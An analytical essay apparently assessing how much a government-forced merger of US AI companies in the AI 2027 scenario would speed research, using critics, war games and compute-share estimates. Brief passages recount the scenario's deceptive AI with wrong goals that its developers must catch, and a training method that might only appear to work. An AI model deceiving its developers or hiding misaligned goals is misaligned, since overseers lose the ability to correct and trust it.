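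The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) treats concentration and speed separately, sorting its five scenarios by how many developers lead and by whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly. In CFG's slowest scenario, developers run short of useful data, and by 2027 the frontier has shifted to smaller, cheaper models that people run locally. A president who pooled the country's chips in that world would gain very little, because developers are short of data rather than chips.

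The *AI 2027* group has also described a way to gain time for safety without a merger. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its *AI 2040* plan, in which the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement and spend a cautious decade on alignment. If China also slows down, the United States can be careful without having five times China's compute. The safety argument for a merger is therefore strongest when no such deal is available.

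### Tabletop exercises

War games could provide evidence that doesn't depend on one group of writers, but so far they have provided little about mergers. AI 2027 doesn't report how often players nationalised or merged companies in the exercises it drew on. Kokotajlo gives one general impression in his comments on the AI Futures Project's Elaris scenario. He found its months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes the pattern seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises.

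A war game can last more than six hours, and an organiser decides on the spot what happens when a player tries something unexpected. If a player merged the American companies and pulled ahead, the size of the gain would mostly reflect the organiser's opinion about compute. The set-up also matters. One game began about nine months before superintelligence, so it assumed a fast takeoff, and it made China unusually worried about AI and unusually competent.

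That game produced a concentration of compute much like the one in *AI 2027*. The share of all AIs running in the leading company's datacentres was 20% at the start and slightly more than half at one point. Either a merger or the missile strikes that destroyed much of the world's compute during the game could have caused this. China also had trouble winning support for a pause, largely because America had so much more compute and influence. This fits the idea that compute gives a country bargaining power, though the players knew from the beginning how important compute was supposed to be.

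Another exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, simulates the AI race between the United States and China and between companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. With that many games, a count of how often players nationalise or merge companies could be useful, provided the rules leave that choice open and don't fix its reward in advance.

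The organisers of the *AGI × Animals Wargame* also used the exercise behind *AI 2027*, running it once unchanged and then adapting it to study animal welfare. Their version had four rounds over three hours and a starting scenario that they described as amateur forecasting. Players took roles that matched their expertise, including governments, AI companies, meat producers and campaigners. *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that when 19 leaders of the animal movement played it in Warsaw in September 2025, moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside. This is weak support for the idea that governments under pressure override other interests. But the starting scenario already included geopolitical stress, and the players were there to test campaign tactics, so the game is a poor guide to what a president would do with five companies' chips.

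## The critics' case that a merger adds little speed or would go badly

Few published critics of AI 2027 discuss the merger. Most dispute the scenario's dates, or the speedups it predicts from automated researchers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, objects that such stories are practically marketing for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money on the belief that AGI is close. The AI Futures Project has also moved its own dates. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments hadn't intervened. None of this is much evidence about the merger. If AIs automate research three years later than in the story, a president could face the same choice then.

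Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, granted that nationalising AI companies might be necessary if superintelligence were about three years away, but warned that leaders who wrongly believed this would nationalise them and stifle the innovation and collaboration that safety research needs. Much of Kannegieter's case for later dates was that language models can't reason, which has aged badly, but the warning about acting on a false deadline still makes sense.

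Gatlen, a reader who accepts most of the scenario's technical forecasts, makes the most direct objection to the merger in a few sentences of a long response. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, gives a fuller account of what could go wrong, though it is about government pressure on AI companies in general. jhallard spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company.

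### Whether OpenBrain's rivals would fall behind

Gatlen thinks the story treats OpenBrain's competitors inconsistently. Alexander explains that the other American companies are missing because takeoff is so fast that a lead of a few months becomes a huge gap in ability. By that reasoning, China's DeepCent should fall far behind too, but it stays close behind OpenBrain until the end.

Gatlen expects several American companies to stay competitive because they can study OpenBrain's released models and hire its people, and top researchers are too scarce for any one company to pull far ahead by recruiting. Google, Meta and xAI also have so much political influence that the government would probably not dare to favour one company or combine their teams and compute. Gatlen gives odds on several other events in the story but not on the merger.

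The political point is about whether a merger would happen. The others are about what it would achieve, and they give some support to each side. If ideas already leak between companies, OpenBrain would learn little from absorbing its rivals, but it would still gain their chips, which are the main thing the merger supplies. Gatlen concedes that stronger consolidation could make OpenBrain the clear winner among American companies, so Gatlen's case is much more that a merger is unlikely than that it wouldn't work.

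Max Harms makes a similar complaint in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Harms thinks it is very wrong to depict one front-runner with competitors at least three months behind. Harms expects trailing companies to keep benefiting from the leader's work, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, and companies publish results and spy on each other.

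Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027* that he now thought the race was closer than he had realised, and that the group's war games don't treat the American companies as one. He still thought one clear leader was a reasonable guess, because leads of a couple of months are normal and the field might return to them in a few years.

If Harms is right, a merger would bring more benefit, because it would end a close domestic race. It would also be harder to arrange, because officials would have to choose between nearly equal companies, and the losers could plausibly argue that they should have received the compute.

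Harms's best-known criticism is that the slowdown branch contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Harms considers the race branch the only realistic path and the slowdown branch an exercise in hope, but grants that the latter wasn't intended to be realistic. The criticism applies to the whole branch, and the merger may well be one of its more believable parts. In about three months, OpenBrain also has to catch a deceptive AI that is better at research than any human and find a training method that gives its successor the right goals.

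The merger's value depends on those other pieces of luck. If the new training method only appeared to work, the merger would have devoted half of the world's AI compute to an AI with the wrong goals.

### A critic whose argument favours pooling

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* rejects the story's pace but gives one of the better reasons to expect a merger to speed up research. It argues that every AI company is short of compute for experiments. A change to a model's architecture may need tests at ten or twelve model sizes before a company risks it in a major training run, and each test can take days or weeks.

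In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has about 25 H100-equivalents of experiment compute for each of its 200,000 AI coders in spring 2027. The reviewer would rather bet on a company with a sixth as many coders and 20% more compute for experiments. On this view, the coders would make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast, while the AI 2027 team expects 5 times.

If AI workers matter less than the AI 2027 team thinks and chips matter more, then chips are the scarce input, and a merger supplies them. Inference Magazine quotes the researcher Sholto Douglas's estimate that Google's Gemini programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. On the same curve, giving OpenBrain 2.5 times the compute would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Douglas's estimate was an offhand remark on a podcast, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but it doesn't support the claim that a merger adds little.

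The review does weaken the case that a merger is urgent. In a slower takeoff, a lead of a few months is worth less. The reviewer also doubts that AI would give one country a decisive advantage over the others, and expects great powers to protect the strategic balance because both sides fear losing deterrence. A president who agreed would have far less reason to close five companies.

### Moving the chips, code and staff

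A company gains nothing from extra chips until it can use them. In a takeoff that lasts months, a long transition could use up all the time the merger was supposed to save. AI 2027 gives no transition time, and OpenBrain has its full advantage within about a month.

A long enough disruption to research during the merger would cancel its benefit. In the story, five months pass between the merger and superintelligence. If research stopped completely during the transition and then ran 1.9 times as fast as before, OpenBrain would get more research done over those five months as long as the stoppage lasted less than about 2.4 months. If the extra compute made research only 1.2 times as fast, a stoppage of three and a half weeks would cancel the gain.

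Assuming a complete stop is too pessimistic, though, because OpenBrain could keep working on its own chips while engineers connect the new ones. The merger would mainly distract people who, in November 2027, are trying to work out whether their AI is lying to them.

By jhallard's estimate, repurposing an existing datacentre can take weeks, provided the receiving company can run it. New chip orders take months or years. Algorithms are harder to transfer than chips because many of them only work with a particular model design. Much of the most valuable knowledge also exists only in people's heads, so a government can't seize it.

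This suggests that the merger in AI 2027 could work fairly well, because it is mostly a transfer of hardware, but that the merged company probably couldn't combine the best methods of six companies quickly.

The best reply to the whole objection is that AI workers could adapt software to unfamiliar machines much faster than people could. In AI 2027, AIs do OpenBrain's coding by November 2027. Superintelligent AIs later do something similar with factories, converting car plants to make robots at greater than wartime speed.

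OpenBrain has just shut down its best AI, and the replacement, Safer-1, still has the wrong goals. Giving it free access to five other companies' datacentres would be a serious risk, and careful checking would use up some of the time it saved. OpenBrain could use the older Agent-3 for some of the work. A transition of one or two months seems more likely than the instant one in the story, and that delay would reduce the benefit without eliminating it.

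### Fewer independent bets

Nobody knows in advance which line of AI research will pay off, so several companies trying different lines may find it sooner than one company would. jhallard describes a field with no reliable recipe, where designers can't explain why their own training runs succeed or disappoint. Early choices also have lasting effects. OpenAI's early investment in reasoning models still showed in its maths and science results in early 2026, and a company's choice of architecture affects what it can try a year later. A merged company would inherit one set of these choices.

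AI 2027 doesn't discuss this drawback for capabilities research. For safety research, the story depicts a gain, because OpenBrain's enlarged team can explore dozens of approaches at once.

DeepCent, China's merged project, chooses a quick fix from hundreds of experts' proposals because it seems workable to everyone present, and the fix fails. Haste and political pressure explain much of the mistake, but a separate Chinese company might have tried something else, or at least objected.

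One reply is that separate companies waste compute because they keep their results secret and presumably repeat many of each other's failed experiments. A merged company could spend that compute on new ideas and assign thousands of AIs to research each approach. But these AIs are copies of the same model and probably share its blind spots, so 300,000 of them provide much less variety than 300,000 different researchers would.

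The loss of speed is probably small over five months, since OpenBrain spends the first part of that time regaining a level of ability it has already reached. If takeoff lasted several years, the loss would be much more serious. The harm to safety could be serious either way, because a second company with its own methods might notice a mistake that everyone at OpenBrain had missed.

### Less competition and less money

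Competition pushes companies to work quickly, so if a government removes it, the remaining company may slow down. In one scenario jhallard sketches, the government picks a champion and directs resources to it. Its competitors leave the market, the champion loses the pressure that made it fast, and America's lead shrinks.

Popular products bring in data for training the next model and revenue that persuades investors to pay for more chips. Once a government shows it is willing to take over one AI company, investors may value all of them less, including the favoured one. That would be dangerous for companies that have promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute on the assumption that they can keep raising money.

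In AI 2027, the forced sale of compute doesn't seem to worry investors. Three months after five of its competitors had to sell it most of their compute, OpenBrain is valued at $10 trillion. Government backing and the prospect of superintelligence might attract investors, but the story doesn't explain why they feel safe after watching the same government shut down the AGI projects of five similar companies.

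Still, I would not expect either problem to slow OpenBrain much before April.

DeepCent is level with OpenBrain in December, which is surely enough competition, and AIs don't work less hard because a rival has shut down. A company that already has its chips usually takes more than five months to run into money trouble, and the government could lend to it in the meantime.

OpenBrain is also an unusual champion because it is the most capable company in the story and works closely with the White House. jhallard sorts AI companies by how capable they are and how willing they are to do what the government wants, and assumes that none is both, because such a company would solve the government's problem. The warning applies better to a real government in a situation where the leading company refuses to cooperate and the willing one is behind.

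### Resistance from companies and employees

A government that takes a company's chips can't make its researchers do their best work. In a thought experiment prompted by the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, jhallard imagines the government forcing the company to remove some of its model's refusals. The job takes twice as long as normal. Three or four key people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. The reorganisations that follow slow down everyone else, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

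The details are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Many leading researchers are already rich and care more about the mission than about another million dollars. They are also hard to replace, even with a lot of money. Meta offered researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, as of early 2026, had still not caught up with the leading companies.

AI 2027 addresses this objection more fully than the others. In its scenario, new security clearance rules in May 2027 lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire some non-Americans, people with suspect politics and people sympathetic to AI safety. The loss is "only somewhat costly" because AIs do so much of the work. In June, removing every human from OpenBrain's research would slow it by half. That is roughly the most speed the company could lose if its staff walked out, and the maximum loss should be smaller by autumn.

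A merger could also add speed and still fail at its main purpose if it lost the wrong people. The slowdown plan relies on people who can judge whether an AI is trustworthy, and jhallard expects them to leave first.

The rival companies could cause trouble too. Their leaders agree to the deal in return for concessions, but engineers who have just lost their projects could be slow to explain how their datacentres work. The new leadership group is full of people with "big egos and more than their share of conflicts", who could argue over whose methods to use. In the story, these conflicts are mostly about who controls the AI and don't seem to delay the research.

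jhallard acknowledges that automation weakens this objection over time. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers fails under government pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives and largely automated research is more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to handle. A government might therefore take control with much less disruption if it waits.

The merger in AI 2027 comes very late, when AIs already do nearly all the research, so employees have about as little leverage as they ever will. But a late merger also leaves the least time to move the chips. A government can time the merger to reduce either employees' leverage or the time pressure, but probably not both.

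### Power in a few hands

A merger could achieve everything its planners want and still be a bad idea, because it could leave a few people in control of the AIs. In AI 2027, the committee that controls the merged project includes the president and several allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate. During the 2028 campaign, that candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow, and wins easily. By 2029, even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AIs, and the government runs a superintelligent surveillance system.

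Critics who don't consider the slowdown branch a good outcome can accept that nearly everyone in it is alive and well off. They object that this depends on the goodwill of perhaps 20 people whom nobody elected to that role. The company that receives its rivals' chips and staff also has a commercial interest in the merger, so officials should be wary when it tells them that only a merger can hold off China.

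The committee is better than a single chief executive, but a seat on it is a poor substitute for a separate company with its own AI and chips. The best defence of the merger here, and a fair one, is that a fast takeoff would concentrate power anyway. Without a merger, OpenBrain's own executives might have ended up in charge, with no rivals or officials sharing control.

The AI 2027 team responds that they don't recommend any of this. They think slowing down was a better choice than racing, but a note beside the two endings warned that their actual recommendations would be "quite different". The team made those recommendations in *AI 2040*, which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, aims to avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands.

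According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would also require datacentres that train frontier models to publish their architectures and training methods. If the deal between the United States and China collapsed, the compute built under it would be destroyed. The team evidently takes the objection seriously. Their answer shows that they don't advocate the merger, but it doesn't defend the merger itself or establish how likely one is.

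A government worried about concentration could also use its power over chips to restrict a company's computing power rather than pool it with others'. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, an alternative scenario, China invades Taiwan, and engineers on the island destroy the world's most important chip factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. With chips scarce and the American public turning against AI, the president signs an order limiting OpenBrain's share of chips so that enough remain for essential services.

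## How much compute could a merger move?

OpenBrain's 20% share of world compute comes from Dean's compute forecast, and the jump to 50% comes from adding its rivals' chips. Both figures are for late 2027, so nobody can check them yet. But Epoch AI's estimate of who was using the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 gives some idea of whether the companies are on course for these shares.

### How the forecast reaches its shares

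Dean began with the world's supply of compute. He expected chips to become about 1.35 times as efficient each year and the industry to make about 1.65 times as many. Together, these would multiply world compute by about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He thought chip packaging and fast memory would limit production, while factories would have plenty of capacity to make the silicon itself.

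Dean then divided the 100 million among the companies that would use it. OpenBrain's four main rivals, Google's AI development, xAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI development, together have 45%, so OpenBrain needs two-thirds of their compute to gain 30 points. It could also gain 29 points by taking everything from xAI, Anthropic and Meta and nothing from Google. Five American projects close in the story, not four, so the fifth is presumably part of the 11% that Dean assigns to the rest of the United States.

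Google's 16% depends on a big change in how it uses its chips. Dean expected Google to own 18% of world compute and to devote 90% of that to advanced AI, up from about 30% in 2024. If Google devoted only half, its AI work would have 9% of world compute, and OpenBrain would need nearly four-fifths of its rivals' chips. The forecast also has xAI owning 9% and using 12%, with no explanation for the 3-point gap.

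### Shares at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's estimates, published in September 2026, are for December 2025 and cover compute used for research, training and serving customers. The shares below assume that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world compute | Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
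| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 20% (as the leader) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 12% |

The world total of operational compute is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. It puts OpenAI's share of operational compute at around 10% to 15%, and the share of all five developers together at probably under half. On the September figures, the five had about 38% of the total if it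 was 16 million, or 51% if it was 12 million.

OpenAI was slightly ahead of Dean's forecast, which gave the leading company about 9% of compute between July 2025 and February 2026, rising later to 20%. The AI Futures Project also found that compute growth in 2025 was mostly on pace with *AI 2027*, even though overall AI progress was slower.

The rivals were much further below the forecast, with about 27% of world compute between them instead of 45%. If OpenAI had taken two-thirds of their compute at the end of 2025, it would have had about 29% of the world's total, or 38% if it had taken all of it.

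This is well short of 50%, but OpenAI would still have had about 2.7 times as much compute as before, slightly more than OpenBrain's 2.5 times. The multiple matters more than the share for research speed, which depends on how much compute a company has. The share matters more for the race with China, where the real figures are also closer to the story than they look. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rented abroad. In a later count by location, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. An American company with 29% would have had roughly three to six times as much compute as all of China, while OpenBrain has five times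 as much as DeepCent.

Epoch AI hasn't yet published equivalent totals for 2026, but spending gives a rough idea of the direction. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and its president testified that it would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Both companies are probably still gaining share. It is harder to tell whether DeepMind and Meta's lab are, because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips.

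### Owning chips and using them

Most of these developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

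If a government closed Anthropic, the chips would therefore go back to Amazon, Google and the other owners, who could rent them to anyone. To get them to OpenBrain, the government would also have to make the cloud companies sign new contracts or transfer the existing ones, which often run for several years. Some datacentres are partly owned by outside investors or serve as security for loans, so investors and lenders would want a say too. In *AI 2027*, the president negotiates with the heads of AI companies. A real negotiation would also need to include the cloud companies, some of which could gain only a customer for their datacentres from a merged AI project.

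Google would enter a merger both as an AI developer and as a supplier of chips to Anthropic. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind uses about 46% of Google's working chips, with a range of roughly a third to two-thirds. The chips that Google rents to Anthropic count towards Anthropic's total, so adding Google's chips to Anthropic's compute would count some chips twice.

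Developers also benefit from some compute that they can't redirect. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own cloud platforms for their own customers. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total, to which it might add as much as 25%. It includes it in Anthropic's total, of which it was probably about 10%. OpenBrain couldn't switch these chips to research just by taking over Anthropic.

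AI companies already rent large amounts of compute to their rivals. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX datacentre in Memphis that had belonged to xAI. It has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for this and part of a second site, Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for a similar amount of compute, starting in October. So a datacentre built for one AI developer can serve another, and the buildings are unlikely to be the main obstacle to a merger.

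These prices also show how much the rivals and their suppliers give up in *AI 2027*. A gain of 30 percentage points in late 2027 is 30 million H100-equivalents. At the price Google agreed to pay, renting that much would cost nearly $100 billion a month. Chips get cheaper, and Dean's projected costs for the leader imply a figure closer to $30 billion a month. But OpenBrain makes only token payments in the story, so somebody would have to cover the rest, and cloud companies that had borrowed to build the datacentres couldn't do so for long.

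The gap between ownership and use also makes 50% easier to reach in one way. The five big owners have far more compute than the AI developers use. The owners use much of it to recommend videos and advertisements, or rent it to businesses through the cloud. A government could have given one developer half of the world's compute in 2025 if it had been willing to take those chips too. But that would have shut down services that many ordinary companies depend on, a much bigger step than closing rival AI projects.

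### Different chips and different software

A merged company would have several kinds of chips. Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the AI compute that the main manufacturers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22% with its own design, the TPU, and Amazon about 5% with chips such as Trainium.

Developers write low-level software to suit a chip's memory and the way it connects to neighbouring chips. A program that runs well on Nvidia chips may run slowly on a TPU, or not at all, until engineers rewrite parts of it. The H100-equivalent doesn't account for this because it measures only a chip's peak calculation speed. Epoch AI warns that it doesn't fully reflect how useful a chip is for a given job.

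OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips in 2025, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much of its rivals' compute would have been familiar:

- SpaceXAI used Nvidia chips almost exclusively.
- Nvidia made about 80% of Meta's compute, and AMD made the rest.
- TPUs made up about three-quarters of Google's fleet, and probably more of DeepMind's.
- Trainium chips used about half of Anthropic's power, with Nvidia chips and TPUs sharing the other half.

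If DeepMind and Meta's lab had the same mix of chips as their parent companies, the four rivals had about 1.8 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips, or 40–55% of their compute. Adding only those chips to OpenAI's would have roughly doubled its compute and given it 22–26% of the world's total. This is a reasonable guess at what a merger could provide in its first weeks, before anyone had rewritten much software.

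The problem should shrink with time. Anthropic already works with all three main types of chips, so its engineers could teach the rest of a merged company if they stayed. OpenAI has signed deals to use AMD and Trainium chips and a custom chip from Broadcom. By late 2027, AIs would also do much of the rewriting.

### Large training runs and small experiments

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then combine their results before taking the next step. If some of the chips are in another state, on a slow connection, the others have to wait for them at every step. Mixing chip types also causes delays, because the fast chips wait for the slow ones. Dean thought it unlikely that OpenAI's datacentres were well enough connected in 2024 for a run larger than its main cluster of about 100,000 H100s. He expected developers to spread their largest runs over perhaps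 two or three datacentres by 2027.

Pooling therefore does little for a single run unless it gives the leader a bigger site, which the leader might not need. By Epoch AI's count, the size of the largest AI datacentre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. If that continued, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, while Dean's forecast implies that OpenBrain's last training run uses about 3 million. The merger would help most if a rival had the largest site, which is quite possible, since several companies have had the largest site at different times.

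Distance matters less for post-training, which improves a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Dean expected post-training to take 95% of the leader's training compute in late 2027. In one common form, many copies of the model attempt tasks, and the developer uses the results to update it. The copies can run at different sites because they mostly just send back finished attempts and receive the updated model from time to time. But every extra site needs a copy of the model weights, which gives spies another place to steal them.

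These problems hardly affect small experiments. A researcher can compare two training methods on one type of chip in one building, and a thousand such tests can run on a thousand clusters with no fast connection between them. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, experiments use almost twice as much of the leader's compute as training runs, so most of the usual technical objections to pooling apply to training runs, the smaller of the two uses.

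Some of the world's compute would still be too scattered to be worth collecting. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that more than 60 of the largest AI datacentres, including some unfinished ones, have capacity equal to only about 27% of the world's working AI compute. The leading developers' chips are less scattered. In late 2025, two campuses in Memphis held nearly all of SpaceXAI's compute, and one campus in Indiana held about 40% of Anthropic's. This makes it fairly believable that OpenBrain could gather two-thirds of its rivals' compute, as the story assumes.

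### Chips that are serving customers

Connections and software wouldn't stop a merged company from using a chip for experiments, but the need to serve paying customers might. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training. There is little sign of spare capacity anywhere. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

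Whether the rivals' customers are still served could affect the gain in research compute more than any technical limit. If OpenAI had taken two-thirds of its rivals' compute at the end of 2025 and cut off everyone those chips were serving, its research compute would have more than quadrupled. If it had kept serving them, and the rivals divided their compute as OpenAI did, the increase would have been about 2.7-fold.

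Under the first option, many of the abandoned customers would presumably turn to OpenAI's own products, which would then need more chips. Businesses that had built their work around a rival's model would complain to the government that had ordered the merger. Dean expected the leader to use only 13% of its compute for customers by late 2027, so dropping them would gain less. If real companies are still using about half, as OpenAI was in 2025, a merger would free less compute for research than the story suggests.

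### The share a merger could deliver

OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic both keep growing a third faster than the world for another two years, and DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI keep the shares they had, OpenAI would have about 19% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. That is almost exactly what Dean forecast for the leader, but OpenAI's four rivals would together have only 33%, compared with the 45% Dean forecast. Adding two-thirds of the rivals' compute would bring OpenAI to about 41%, and it would need nearly all of their compute to reach 50%.

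If all five developers grew that fast, the rivals would have 49% and the merger would work as it does in *AI 2027*, giving OpenAI about 52%. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects even more concentration, with Anthropic and OpenAI alone controlling most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) put the largest single holder at 25.4% at the start of 2028. Google already owned about that much at the end of 2025, so the forecasters don't seem to expect a merger as large as OpenBrain's by the start of 2028.

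About 40% is therefore a better central guess than 50% for a merger in late 2027. This estimate depends on the two fastest-growing developers continuing to gain share, cloud companies handing over their contracts, and the merged company being able to use two-thirds of its rivals' chips. The figure would be closer to 30% if the developers' shares stayed at their 2025 levels, and lower still in the first weeks if OpenAI could use only Nvidia chips. At 40%, OpenAI would have slightly more than twice the compute it had before the merger.

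## How much faster would the extra compute make research

The research speedup from two and a half times the compute depends mostly on the returns exponent, which people guess is anywhere from less than 0.1 to 1. The merger would barely speed up research at the low end of that range, while at the high end OpenBrain would do a year's research in about five months.

### Clues in the takeoff forecast

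The takeoff forecast doesn't model a merger, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgement of how much a chip shortage would slow AI researchers is useful here. They needed it to work out how fast those researchers would go.

Their forecast takes AI from the best human coder to superintelligence in three steps:

| Step | Humans alone | Progress multiplier | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best coder to best AI researcher | 4 years | 5 rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
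| Best AI researcher to one vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25 rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

These are medians, and very uncertain ones. For the last step, the 80% range for humans alone runs from 2.4 years to a million.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for compute when they estimated the multiplier of 25. They imagined every researcher at a company working 30 times as fast, which would leave each with a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. To estimate the effect, they relied on two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 answers, the median researcher expected ten times the compute to make their work 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers expected 1.18 times, and thought that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their current speed. Frontier research probably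 needs more chips than the safety researchers' work does, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%, and then guessed 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who were 30 times as fast would therefore make progress only about seven times as fast. Adding many more AI workers, all as good as the best human, raised the estimated speedup to about 26 times.

If research would run at 40% speed with a tenth of the compute, the implied returns exponent is 0.4, and the merger would make OpenBrain's research 1.4 times as fast. The answers about gaining compute imply a lower exponent, roughly 0.07 to 0.3, and a speedup of 1.07 to 1.3 times.

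For late 2027, 0.4 seems the better guess. By then OpenBrain has far more AI researchers than its chips can keep busy, so a merger would partly relieve a severe compute shortage. That makes the question about losing compute a closer match than the one about gaining it. Still, the number is based on six people's answers and an adjustment made by eye.

Another part of the forecast implies a larger speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that if a company gave its best team all of its compute instead of a fifth, the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast today, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With superhuman coders, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended, and the team might go five times as fast, which would raise its exponent from about 0.25 to 1. A whole company would speed up less, since it would have to spend some of its new chips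 on less promising ideas, but automation should make extra chips more useful there too.

### The rule the story seems to follow

The treaty appendix in AI 2027 implies an exponent of 1, and so do the figures for August 2027, when DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and progresses half as fast. With that exponent, OpenBrain should do research five times as fast as DeepCent in December, but by February OpenBrain's progress multiplier is only 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent.

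This lead is tiny. According to the takeoff forecast, humans would take 19 years to get from 25 to 250. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 150 to 200 is about an eighth of that distance, so it would take humans about 2.4 years, or less than a week at DeepCent's speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier as if its AIs were working with OpenBrain's projected staff and compute, so the multipliers of 200 and 150 compare the quality of the two companies' AIs, and OpenBrain's actual research would be further ahead than they suggest. But this makes an exponent of 1 harder to believe, because a company that had researched five times as fast for two months should have a much better AI by then. The August figures don't fit the definition well either. DeepCent's multiplier was 10 and OpenBrain's was 25, which would put DeepCent at 40% of OpenBrain's pace. Its shortage of chips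 should lower that further, but the text gives its pace as half of OpenBrain's.

OpenBrain's spending on safety and the American cyberattacks on DeepCent also distort the comparison, in opposite directions, so readers can't recover a single exponent from the story. The writers probably used a rule of thumb in the appendix and a looser intuition for the race, and the race suggests an exponent well below 1.

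### The growth formula

Economists have a standard formula for how research effort turns into new ideas, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, measured by how much they multiply the value of its training compute, and dA/dt is how fast A improves. E is experiment compute. λ is the returns exponent, and the exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as the algorithms improve.

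If a merger multiplies E by 2.5, research immediately becomes 2.5^λ times as fast. That is 2.5 times as fast if λ is 1, 1.7 times if λ is 0.6, and 1.3 times if λ is 0.3.

The speedup then fades, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones sooner. Its compute would also have grown without the merger. At the 3.4-fold yearly growth in Dean's forecast, the merger gives the company a one-time gain equal to about nine months of growth. If growth then continues at the same rate, the formula implies that the merged company ends up about nine months ahead of where it would have been. A higher exponent means it reaches that lead sooner, but doesn't change the size of the lead.

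Here is how far ahead of its unmerged self a company would be after five months, when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in the story, if the new chips worked at once and its algorithms had been improving at a steady rate:

| Returns exponent | Research speed just after the merger | Lead after five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | 4.6 months |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 2.9 months |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.4 months |

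The leads are measured in months of progress at the ordinary pace. In a takeoff, AI workers would make a month's worth of that progress in much less than a month, so the calendar time saved could be much shorter.

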